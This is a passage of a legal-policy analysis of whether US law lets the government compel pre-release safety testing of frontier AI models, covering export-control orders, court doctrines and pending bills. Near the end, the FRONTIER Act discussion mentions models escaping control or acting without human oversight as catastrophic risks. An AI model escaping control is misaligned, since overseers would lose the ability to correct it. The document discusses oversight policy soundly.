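No court has ruled on the order, as far as public records show. Anthropic obeyed it and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June because it had lost access to Fable 5 and its software developers included Canadians working in Canada. Legion claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and asked the court to set it aside (NDTV, *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which gave the company most of what it had asked for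 and left the judge little to decide.

A developer that sued on its own behalf usually could not rely on the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Act from it. The developer would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. The first argument would be fairly strong against a worldwide ban on remote use, but the developer would have to obey the letter or risk prosecution while it waited for a judge to rule.

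### The request to OpenAI

Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, wondered who would stop the government from doing the same to another company, "like OpenAI". Two days after he sued, news broke that OpenAI was holding back its next model at the government's request.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The day before the news broke, Lutnick spoke with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, because he wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had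 tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reported that Altman told his staff officials would approve access customer by customer.

OpenAI agreed, and began a preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that OpenAI had not expected such severe limits. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this process "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from ordinary users and people defending computer systems. The company went along because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

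CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to everyone two days later. A person familiar with the matter told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official cited Executive Order 14409, which doesn't authorize mandatory preclearance.

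The official was right about the law. Neither White House office regulates AI companies, and nobody has published an order or letter requiring OpenAI to wait. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limits as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June without breaking any known order.

But OpenAI would have taken a big risk by launching. Two weeks earlier, its closest competitor had lost its best model because of a Commerce letter that arrived late on a Friday. Commerce could have sent OpenAI the same letter within hours of a launch. Kessler came close to saying so in July, when Representative Ami Bera questioned whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets a model when its developer won't take the voluntary path, and that the industry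 is now aware of this.

It is hard to say how much extra testing the threat produced. OpenAI had shown the model to officials for about a month before the preview and already had an agreement with CAISI, so it would probably have accepted some testing anyway. The pressure had a clearer effect on the release, which OpenAI limited to a few approved customers for 13 days against its wishes.

### Serving only Americans

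In theory, a developer could avoid the license requirement in an is-informed letter by excluding foreigners. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes that the June directive did not order a general shutdown. A developer that served only US citizens and permanent residents inside the country, and kept foreign staff away from the model, would export nothing and need no license.

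The developer would have to check who its users are and where they are. An American on vacation in Paris would still receive answers outside the United States, and under Lutnick's broad reading that might be an export. Business customers are harder to check because the developer doesn't know whom they employ. A hospital in Chicago may have nurses on work visas, so the developer would have to make the hospital promise to keep them off the system. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls. Anthropic couldn't build them immediately, but a developer that had prepared for a letter could probably launch with a small number of verified users.

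The developer's own employees are the bigger problem. Frontier developers depend on foreign researchers who need to work with the weights. If BIS sent a letter months before release, those researchers would need licenses to do their jobs. BIS's legal case is also stronger here, because an engineer who handles the weights gets much closer to the technology than a customer does. The developer could still argue that weights are closer to object code than to technology, since no one can read them, but it would have to do so while some of its researchers were barred from working with the weights. Lutnick's first letter put Anthropic in this position, and Rozenshtein noted the irony that it might exclude people the company needed to fix the problem.

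A developer that refused testing could therefore release an untested model to verified Americans on day 30 without violating export law. It would lose its foreign customers and perhaps some of its best researchers. Most companies would rather let CAISI run its tests, but one that cared enough about refusing could accept those losses.

A developer could also publish the weights for anyone to download. The regulations don't apply to software that a company has made public without restrictions, and export controls have so far left open-weight models alone. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says this is because nobody can contain the weights after publication. It would be perverse if export law were least useful against the one kind of release that no company can reverse. BIS might send a letter before the developer uploaded the files,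 but the developer would argue that publishing software takes it outside the regulations, and it isn't clear how a court would respond.

### Getting a test in return for a license

Suppose the refusing developer wants to serve its foreign customers. Commerce sends it a letter on day 1, and it applies for a license the next day. BIS's rules give the government up to 90 days to decide an ordinary application or pass it to the president, so the developer may well have no answer by day 30. During the review, BIS can ask the developer questions. It can also attach conditions to a license, and might require that CAISI first test the model and its safeguards.

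If use of the model is an export, that condition would probably be lawful, provided the test related to the reason for the control. The two-week network trial would qualify, since it would show how useful the model might be to a hostile intelligence service. BIS could justify a test of whether the model helps make pathogens under its separate rules on weapons of mass destruction. A test of how the model talks to lonely teenagers would relate to neither. The developer could also refuse the test, give up the license and sell only in the United States, so even under export controls the penalty is for exporting without a license, not for refusing the test.

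Anthropic reached this bargain without having to apply for a license. It agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models in return for the withdrawal of the license requirement, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic failed to do so, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Anthropic also announced that it would give government partners earlier access to new models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that they can test the models and safeguards alongside its technical staff before a broad release.

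This arrangement is close to compelled testing of a company's future models. The tests would be new and would happen before release, and Anthropic has reason to fear another letter if it backs out. But the arrangement covers only Anthropic, which supports mandatory testing and describes these tests as partly a continuation of nearly two years of voluntary work. A developer that opposed testing might sue, and Commerce would then have to persuade a judge that answering an ordinary user's question is an export.

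Anthropic let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the government still restricted the model three days after it. If testing doesn't protect a company from such an order, the threat of an order gives the company less reason to agree to testing. The administration could fix this by promising not to restrict models that pass specified tests, but it hasn't published any such promise.

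### Two emergency statutes

The president might try the International Emergency Economic Powers Act instead. It lets him block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, once he declares a national emergency over an unusual foreign threat. The Treasury Department already uses it to stop Americans from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so the president could conceivably ban developers from serving a model to named foreign countries. Harvard Law Review's essay also considers a 2019 order that declared an emergency over technology from foreign adversaries, but concludes that it was designed for imports. The Act has worse problems as a way to get a model tested. Congress exempted informational materials from it, and a developer with only American customers could argue that no foreigner has an interest in what it sells. The Supreme Court has also held that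 the Act's broad language does not authorize tariffs. Even a valid order would only stop transactions with foreigners. It would not require the developer to test the model or give it to CAISI.

The Communications Act of 1934 is an even less likely source of power. Section 706 (47 U.S.C. 606) lets the president close facilities for wire communication, or have the government use them, if he proclaims a war or threat of war. Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph networks. A lawyer could argue that a data center answering questions over fiber-optic cable is also such a facility, but a model is something people reach through a network, much as they reach a bank or a newspaper. To use section 706 against a company that had declined a two-week test, the president would have to proclaim a threat of war on that basis. If a court accepted that, he could take over the building and its connections,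 and the government would owe the owner compensation. He would still need the developer's engineers to prepare a version of the model for testing, and section 706 doesn't require them to help.

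## Constitutional and judicial limits on stretching old statutes

The Supreme Court has several times since 2021 rejected claims of agency power based on a statute's broad wording and good purpose, and judges defer to the president on national security only up to a point. Government lawyers defending a testing order would make much the same argument whichever old statute the government chose. They would argue that Congress wrote the statute broadly to prevent a certain kind of harm, that a model that can shut down a hospital's computers threatens that kind of harm, and that judges leave national security to the president.

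### Who decides what a broad statute means

From 1984 to 2024, a court that found a statute ambiguous had to accept the federal agency's reading if it was "permissible", even if the judges preferred another. Six Supreme Court justices voted to abandon this rule, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case brought by fishing companies that objected to paying for the observers a federal agency required on their boats.

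Since the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo, judges have had to decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claimed that its right to inspect a company's "property" under section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets it run a developer's model, it would have to persuade a judge that this is the best reading of the statute. Before the ruling, it might have won by showing that the reading was reasonable.

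Judges still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since. In a dispute over exports, this would help the developer, because Commerce's export bureau said as early as 2009 that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress can also deliberately leave a decision to an agency, and the Supreme Court has told judges to respect that choice while enforcing its limits. Section 705 does this by letting the president demand information he considers "necessary or appropriate". A judge would probably let officials choose which test reports they need, but would decide independently whether ordering a new test counts as obtaining information.

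### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court (2022) set out in *West Virginia v. EPA*, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Congress had let the EPA base limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency decided that the best system included burning less coal nationwide. It set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without shifting production to cleaner sources, and it expected coal's share of electricity to fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. The majority held that a change of that size required more than a plausible reading of the statute, because Congress rarely hands such decisions to agencies in vague language.

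The EPA lost even though it was pursuing the law's own purpose of reducing pollution. The government also lost when it suspended evictions to slow the spread of COVID-19, and when OSHA issued its vaccine rule. Showing that AI attacks are the kind of danger an old law addresses would therefore not be enough to win.

The government could argue that testing a few models isn't a major question. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover no more than 15 companies, and a two-week test would cost a frontier developer little. By comparison, the Court has applied the major questions doctrine to the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans and to a vaccine rule covering 84 million people. The developer would answer that judges should consider the whole power the agency claims, not just one use of it. An agency that can make any developer wait for a test can decide when products with millions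 of users reach the market. The answer probably depends on the order's terms. An order that required a single test and ended on a fixed date would have a fair chance of escaping the doctrine, but one that kept a model off the market until officials were satisfied with the results would have very little chance.

The age of the statute also matters, though less than critics sometimes suggest. The law firm MBHB's *Constitutional Collision* doubts that a court would read the FTC's 1914 statute to let the agency displace state rules on an AI tool from last year. But Congress writes general laws partly to cover new inventions, and nobody thinks the FTC needs a new statute to pursue false advertising of a chatbot. The objection is stronger when an agency has had a law for decades and has never used the power it now claims under it. No agency appears to have used section 705 or the FTC Act to order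 a test of general-purpose software.

### The ruling on tariffs

The Supreme Court returned to the doctrine in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property after declaring an emergency. President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner, and sometimes changed the rates within days. On 20 February the Court ruled 6–3 that the Act doesn't authorize tariffs.

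The justices split into three camps, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes:

| Justices | Tariffs under the Act | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, even in an emergency |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because an ordinary reading gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Satisfied by the Act's wording, and doesn't apply to foreign affairs anyway |

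No majority therefore applied the doctrine in this case. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, noted that justices nevertheless embraced it in different ways in four separate opinions. Justice Gorsuch wants Congress to speak precisely before a court finds that it gave away a major power. Justice Barrett thinks the doctrine is just a way of reading words in context, and would accept less obvious clues that Congress granted the power. But even Gorsuch thought "tax on imported goods" would have worked as well as "tariff", so a testing law presumably wouldn't have to mention artificial intelligence, as long as it clearly gave an agency power to test products like frontier models.

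The part of the opinion that all six justices joined may be more of a problem for a testing order, because it doesn't depend on the doctrine. The justices found that when Congress means to grant the power to tax imports, it uses words like "duty". We can make the same comparison for testing. Congress expressly gave the FAA and the EPA the power to require tests of aircraft and chemicals, but it included no such language in section 705 or in the FTC's authority to demand special reports.

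Justice Kagan also looked at the surrounding words. She combined the emergency statute's nine verbs and eleven objects into 99 possible powers, and none of the 98 besides the one in dispute involved raising money. Section 705 gives the power to take testimony, require records and reports, and inspect. An order to run a new experiment would look out of place among these powers, though less so than a tax among trade restrictions, because testing a machine is related to inspecting it.

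The government could also distinguish the tariff case by pointing out that a testing order raises no money. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the need for clear language was especially strong because the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. The emergency statute's verbs also include "investigate" and "compel", which sound closer to testing than "regulate" does to taxing. But like the statute's other verbs, they apply only to property in which a foreigner has an interest.

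### Whether national security changes the answer

Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs. He noted that the Supreme Court had never applied it to a foreign affairs statute. In his view, Congress writes those laws broadly to give the president room to respond to events abroad. One of his examples was *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004). After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress authorized the president to use "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention. The Court still let the military detain an American citizen who had taken up arms with the Taliban, because capturing enemy fighters is a normal part of war. A government lawyer could argue by analogy that the power to control exports of dangerous technology includes the power to find out how dangerous it is.

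Gorsuch accepted part of this. He thought the doctrine might have less force when a statute overlaps with powers that the Constitution gives the president directly, such as wartime detention. The government had conceded that presidents have no such power over peacetime tariffs. They may also have none over export controls, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Gorsuch cited a scholar who thinks the president has no independent power to regulate it. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that touch on foreign affairs.

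This exception would help the government most with an export order. Three justices would read export law without requiring a clearer statement, so the government would need two more votes. Kagan's group would also read the law in the ordinary way, but an order like the one against Fable 5 is weakest under that reading, because letting a foreigner use a model remotely doesn't fit the definition of an export well.

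An order to test a model sold to Americans would be harder to call foreign affairs. Gorsuch asked whether climate change and the pandemic would count as well, since both were global. The three dissenters had all ruled against the government in cases on those subjects. But Kavanaugh has also described his exception as covering national security, and the government would certainly describe a hacking test that way. It might then hope to form a majority from his group and Kagan's. All three members of her group would have let the government cancel student loans under a broadly worded statute, and Kagan and Sotomayor would also have upheld the vaccine rule and the EPA's plan. But the government would have to explain to Kagan's group why Congress gave other agencies an express power to order tests and left it out here.

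Judges are much more willing to defer to officials about the facts of a threat than about what a statute authorizes. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and gave weight to the government's predictions about what China might do with users' data. But Congress had passed that law specifically for apps like TikTok. A judge may well accept the NSA's assessment that an AI model is dangerous and still find that no statute authorizes any agency to require testing.

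### Search and inspection

If a court found that a statute authorized the test, the developer could still challenge the test under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The amendment protects companies, though less fully than people.

Courts would almost certainly enforce an agency's demand for existing test results. They enforce most FTC demands under *Morton Salt*, a 1950 case in which the FTC had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order about their pricing. The Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that a company is following the law, as long as the inquiry is within the agency's authority.

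Running the model is more like entering a factory. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court held that OSHA's inspectors needed a warrant to enter a workplace if the owner objected, although they could get one under a routine inspection plan without suspecting that owner of a violation. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a city ordinance that let police read a hotel's guest register whenever they asked, with up to six months in jail for owners who refused, because owners had no chance to go to a neutral decision-maker before being punished. The Court makes exceptions for closely regulated industries, but as of *Patel* it had recognized only four (liquor, guns, mining and automobile junkyards), and AI development isn't much like any of them.

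A testing order would probably satisfy *Patel* if the agency let the developer challenge it in court and imposed penalties only after the developer lost. Testing the model on the developer's own computers would make the search more reasonable, because the weights would stay there. The Fourth Amendment therefore affects how the government can require a test much more than whether it can. If the release is 30 days away, though, even a short hearing could use up much of the time for testing.

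### Compelled speech and prior restraint

A developer could also argue that a duty to report test results forces it to speak. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court held that California probably violated the First Amendment by making licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. But the majority said it wasn't questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long allowed, or the disclosure of purely factual and uncontroversial information about products.

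The government can answer that a confidential report to an agency isn't a message to customers, and that companies file factual reports with agencies all the time. That argument seems right for a report on whether a model got into a simulated network. It would be less convincing if officials asked the developer to judge whether its model was politically biased. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court did so because the reports required the companies to take positions on contested subjects.

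The developer's other speech argument is that the delay amounts to a prior restraint, an official order that stops speech before it happens. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 an appeals court panel in San Francisco ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline and no adequate review by a court. Those rules were an earlier version of the export regulations that Commerce cited against Fable 5.

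*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, the government then loosened its encryption rules, and no appeals court ever gave a final answer. The panel had also limited its ruling to source code, which people write by hand and can read, unlike a model's weights.

A developer might therefore argue that the model's answers are the speech. Courts haven't settled this. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, and the company claimed First Amendment protection for the chatbot's words. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, declined to throw out the case on that ground, saying she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could consider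 the question. Justice Barrett had questioned in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) whether a person is really expressing anything when an AI tool decides which posts to remove. RealPage, which makes software that suggests rents to landlords, also claims a First Amendment right to use AI for its recommendations, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court*.

Developers have some basis for a First Amendment claim, because their staff decide how a model should talk and what it should refuse, and people have a right to receive information even when no human wrote it for them. Even if courts accept that claim, the government can defend a hacking test by arguing that it measures what a model can do and is unrelated to the opinions the model expresses. Courts usually uphold rules of that kind if they serve an important interest and don't restrict much more speech than necessary.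 A two-week test with a firm deadline would probably be upheld, but an order to hold the model until further notice would look much more like the system that Bernstein challenged.

Officials may not use a test to punish a company for its views, as Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon shows. This holds whatever judges decide about AI output.

### Trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and trade secrets can be property. The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), also involved safety testing. Before companies could sell a pesticide, they had to give the EPA their research on it, and the agency could release some of that data to the public or use it to assess a competitor's product. Monsanto said this destroyed the value of its secrets.

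The Supreme Court's answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so using or disclosing them in breach of that guarantee could be a taking. From 1978 the law specified how the EPA would use companies' data. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted after that, since it knew the terms and chose to sell pesticides anyway. Even where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but couldn't stop the program.

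Most testing would take nothing from the developer under this ruling, because the developer's secrets keep their value if evaluators don't disclose how the model works. The secrets could lose value if they leaked, or if an agency passed what it learned to a competitor that sells to the government.

The harder question is whether the government can require companies to give up secrets as a condition of selling a product at all. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court ruled for raisin growers who had to hand over part of their crop under a price-support program. The government relied on *Monsanto*, but the majority said that selling raisins isn't a special government benefit and contrasted raisins with dangerous pesticides. A developer would argue that its model is an ordinary product like raisins, and the government would reply that the model's hacking ability makes it more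 like a pesticide. The pesticide comparison seems fair for a model that has shown dangerous abilities, but for an untested model it assumes what the test is supposed to find out.

### What Congress could and couldn't change

Congress could remove the objections about statutory power by passing a law that requires developers of specified models to let an agency test them before release. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine concern what Congress has already authorized, and with such a law a court wouldn't have to infer the agency's authority. Even a clearly worded executive order can't supply that authorization.

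A vague new law, such as one letting the president take "appropriate measures" to make AI safe, would solve much less. A developer could repeat most of its arguments about old statutes and add that Congress had handed over its lawmaking power without enough guidance. The Court has for decades been lenient in applying the nondelegation doctrine, which limits such transfers of power, but some justices want to tighten it. Justice Thomas, as The Volokh Conspiracy noted, ties the doctrine partly to due process. He would let Congress give away broad power over tariffs, because he regards importing as a privilege, but he would be stricter about rules that deprive people of their property. He could therefore view a domestic testing order more skeptically than the tariffs he voted to uphold.

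The constitutional objections would also apply to a new law. Congress can't override them by statute, but it can write the law to avoid most of them. A law that gave developers access to a judge before any penalty, set a deadline for the test, required factual disclosures and protected trade secrets would be in a strong position. Without the deadline, the law could be challenged as a prior restraint even if it clearly defined the agency's power.

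### How a weak order can still work

A developer must respond to an order long before the courts settle whether it is lawful. In the tariff litigation, a trial judge ruled for two small businesses in spring 2025, but the injunction was stayed during the appeal, according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Supreme Court ruled about ten months after the businesses sued. By then the government had collected more than $200 billion, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *Media Roundup* notes that the justices gave no guidance on whether or how to refund it.

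Delay can also hurt the government. The Supreme Court suspended the EPA's coal plan in 2016, before it took effect, and the plan never went into force. So a judge's initial ruling matters a great deal. Anthropic got one of its two Pentagon blacklistings suspended within weeks of suing, but the other has stayed in force.

Whether delay helps the refusing developer would depend on what the order required. Suppose an agency orders the developer on day 1 to hand over its model for the two-week network trial, but doesn't forbid the release on day 30. Evaluators need the model by about day 16 to finish in time, so if the developer's lawyers can keep the dispute in court until then, the company can release the model untested. If the agency instead forbids the release until the test is done, the developer can't sell the model while the case is in court, and it needs a judge to act quickly. A weak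 legal argument for an order that blocks release can therefore help the government more than a better argument for an order that only requires testing.

A company that receives an order can normally sue, and so can anyone else the order harms, as Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech did over Fable 5. But since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction generally protects only the parties that sued, so one developer's victory may not protect others. An informal request is harder to challenge. When White House officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, they issued no known order that a judge could strike down. The Supreme Court allowed a suit over informal threats in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), but the National Rifle Association had alleged that a New York official pressured insurers to punish the group's advocacy. A developer would need similar evidence that officials were trying to suppress its speech.

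Some developers will obey because they fear the penalties. Few executives would risk prison under export law to test their lawyers' advice. A company that obeys also loses sales, and it usually can't recover those losses from the federal government even if it later wins in court. This is a good argument for an early injunction, because judges look for harm that money can't repair afterward, but it also gives the company a good reason to accept a two-week test and resume sales.

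The government has its own reasons to settle. Rozenshtein observed in June that a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. Officials also risk a ruling that would permanently take the power away from them. Companies also have quieter options than a lawsuit. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount that "a few last-minute calls" were enough to stop May's draft executive order. A company with that kind of access may not want to risk it by suing the same officials.

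The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a system of de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. That fairly describes what happened to Anthropic, but it goes too far if it means that every developer now needs permission. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that a company that opts out of the June framework faces commercial and reputational consequences but no legal penalty. A developer willing to accept those consequences, and to sue if Commerce sent it a letter, could still release its model untested if a judge acted in time.

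Such a developer could also try to continue its lawsuit after the government backed down. In *West Virginia v. EPA*, the justices decided the case even though the agency told them it wouldn't enforce the old coal plan. They put a heavy burden on the government to show that it wouldn't do the same thing again. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the license requirement on Anthropic's models, which would make that hard to show. But the developer would have to want a ruling enough to keep paying for the lawsuit once its model was back on sale. Anthropic never sued over the letter, so Commerce can send a similar one to the next developer with no court decision against the first one.

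## What proposed laws would add

No statute clearly lets a federal agency obtain an unreleased general-purpose model, order a new test of it, or delay its release until the results arrive. Congress could grant all three powers in one law, but each of the main bills would grant a different combination. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model but wouldn't give government evaluators access to models.

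The table compares five American proposals with the European Union's AI Act, the only one of the six in force.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Who tests | Must the developer give access? | When | If it refuses | Who can block release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Makers of "covered foundation models" | NSA | Yes | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 | It generally can't release the model | NSA, until its deadline passes |
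| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anyone whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train | Energy Department | Yes, including the weights | Duty applies before release; no date for the test | At least $1 million a day, and no release | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers, by computing, revenue and spending | The developer, plus a private verifier for the largest | Yes, to private auditors and verifiers | Risk report by release day; verifier's reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million a day | Commerce Secretary, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
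| Senate draft | Makers of the most advanced models | In dispute | Text not public | Text not public | Text not public | The government, subject to a court challenge |
| Anthropic's draft | The largest developers | The developer, plus outside evaluators | Evaluators must review the models | Regularly | Text not public | A federal judge, at Commerce's request |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | European Commission, or experts it appoints | Yes | After release | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission, which can restrict or recall a model |

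### NSA review before release

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the bill would require a developer to give the NSA access to a covered model, or a substantially modified version of one, before releasing it. The developer would also have to share information about the model's training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the rules in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA.

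The NSA would have "full access", according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If that includes a version with reduced safeguards, government evaluators would be entitled to what CAISI now gets only from willing companies.

If the refusing developer gives in and hands over its model on day 1, the NSA has time for the two-week network trial and can send its recommendations by day 30. The developer must generally carry them out before it releases the model. If the NSA extends its review, the release could slip to day 60. If the NSA hasn't finished by then, the developer may release the model anyway.

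The rules would need to start the 30-day period only once the NSA had working access to the model. If the period began when a developer notified the government, a company could send the notice, keep the model to itself and wait for the deadline to pass. If it began with access, a developer that refused access would have no lawful way to release its model, which would be a serious penalty even without a fine.

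### Energy Department tests without a pass mark

A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed that the Energy Department do the testing instead. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the department 90 days to set up a program of standardized, classified tests. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over whatever the program needed, which could include a model's code, training data and weights. Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office has drafted a much broader AI bill, and the headings in one of its titles match this program.

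The department would send each developer a report on the risks it found, but a developer that took part could release its model however badly it scored. The senators wanted evidence that Congress could use to write later rules, and the Energy Secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

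The bill comes close to meeting all four conditions for compelled testing, but it is vague about timing. It bans release by anyone who isn't taking part, without defining what taking part means or when a test must finish. A developer that had supplied everything the department asked for could argue that it was complying and release the model on day 30, when the network trial was only half done. Officials could also hold up a release by asking for more, because the bill doesn't limit how long they can do this.

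### Audits and emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Three House Republicans and three Democrats introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan. A developer's duties would depend on its size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report by release day, with the results of any catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its safety framework. It would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as losing control of a model, to Commerce within 72 hours of learning of them.
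- A company that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish such a framework and follow it. An outside auditor would check each year that it did.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a private verifier, holding a Commerce Department license, to judge whether its safety measures were adequate.

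This bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

The bill would probably impose a mild form of compelled testing on the two larger groups of companies. Each company's framework would have to explain how the company assesses whether each model has dangerous abilities and how it uses the results to decide on release. A company that didn't follow its framework could owe up to $1 million a day. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks and might require something like the network trial. But the company would run the trial, choose its own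 risk thresholds and decide whether to release the model.

A new company could avoid most of these requirements. A lab that had spent $20 billion but earned almost nothing would have to produce only the release-day report and the incident reports, and without a framework it might have no assessments to publish. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learned to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

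The Under Secretary could order a company with a verifier to get an extra assessment at any time, for instance to monitor a significant change in risk. A powerful new model would probably count as such a change. The verifier could demand access to the company's records, staff and systems. But the company wouldn't have to wait for the result before releasing the model. It would have to tell Commerce how it planned to respond to the verifier's recommendations, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to follow them.

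The Commerce Secretary would have to issue an emergency order to stop a release. Suppose an employee warns Commerce on day 25 that the refusing developer's model can disable a city's water system. On day 28 the Secretary could suspend the release with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent. The developer would have until day 38 to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would lapse by day 73 unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on new findings. Before a final order, the developer could bring only constitutional claims to court.

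The Secretary could issue the provisional order without testing the model. But each order must state what would end it, which might include a good result in an independent test. The Secretary could therefore use the order to get a test, though only after finding signs of an imminent catastrophe. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day and, if willful, bring up to ten years in prison. Orders could also cover internal use, so Commerce could have acted on the unreleased model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

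The bill would also take away some of the power that agencies now claim. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model for posing an imminent catastrophic risk except through an emergency order. The government might still be able to send a letter like the one against Fable 5 by saying it was acting on a smaller risk, that the model would reach the wrong foreign buyer. Officials would then have an incentive to understate the danger.

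In return for federal rules, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office cites laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of laws that impose such duties. Safety groups had already attacked a broader three-year ban in the sponsors' June draft. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill would override state law on fewer subjects, but with no end date.

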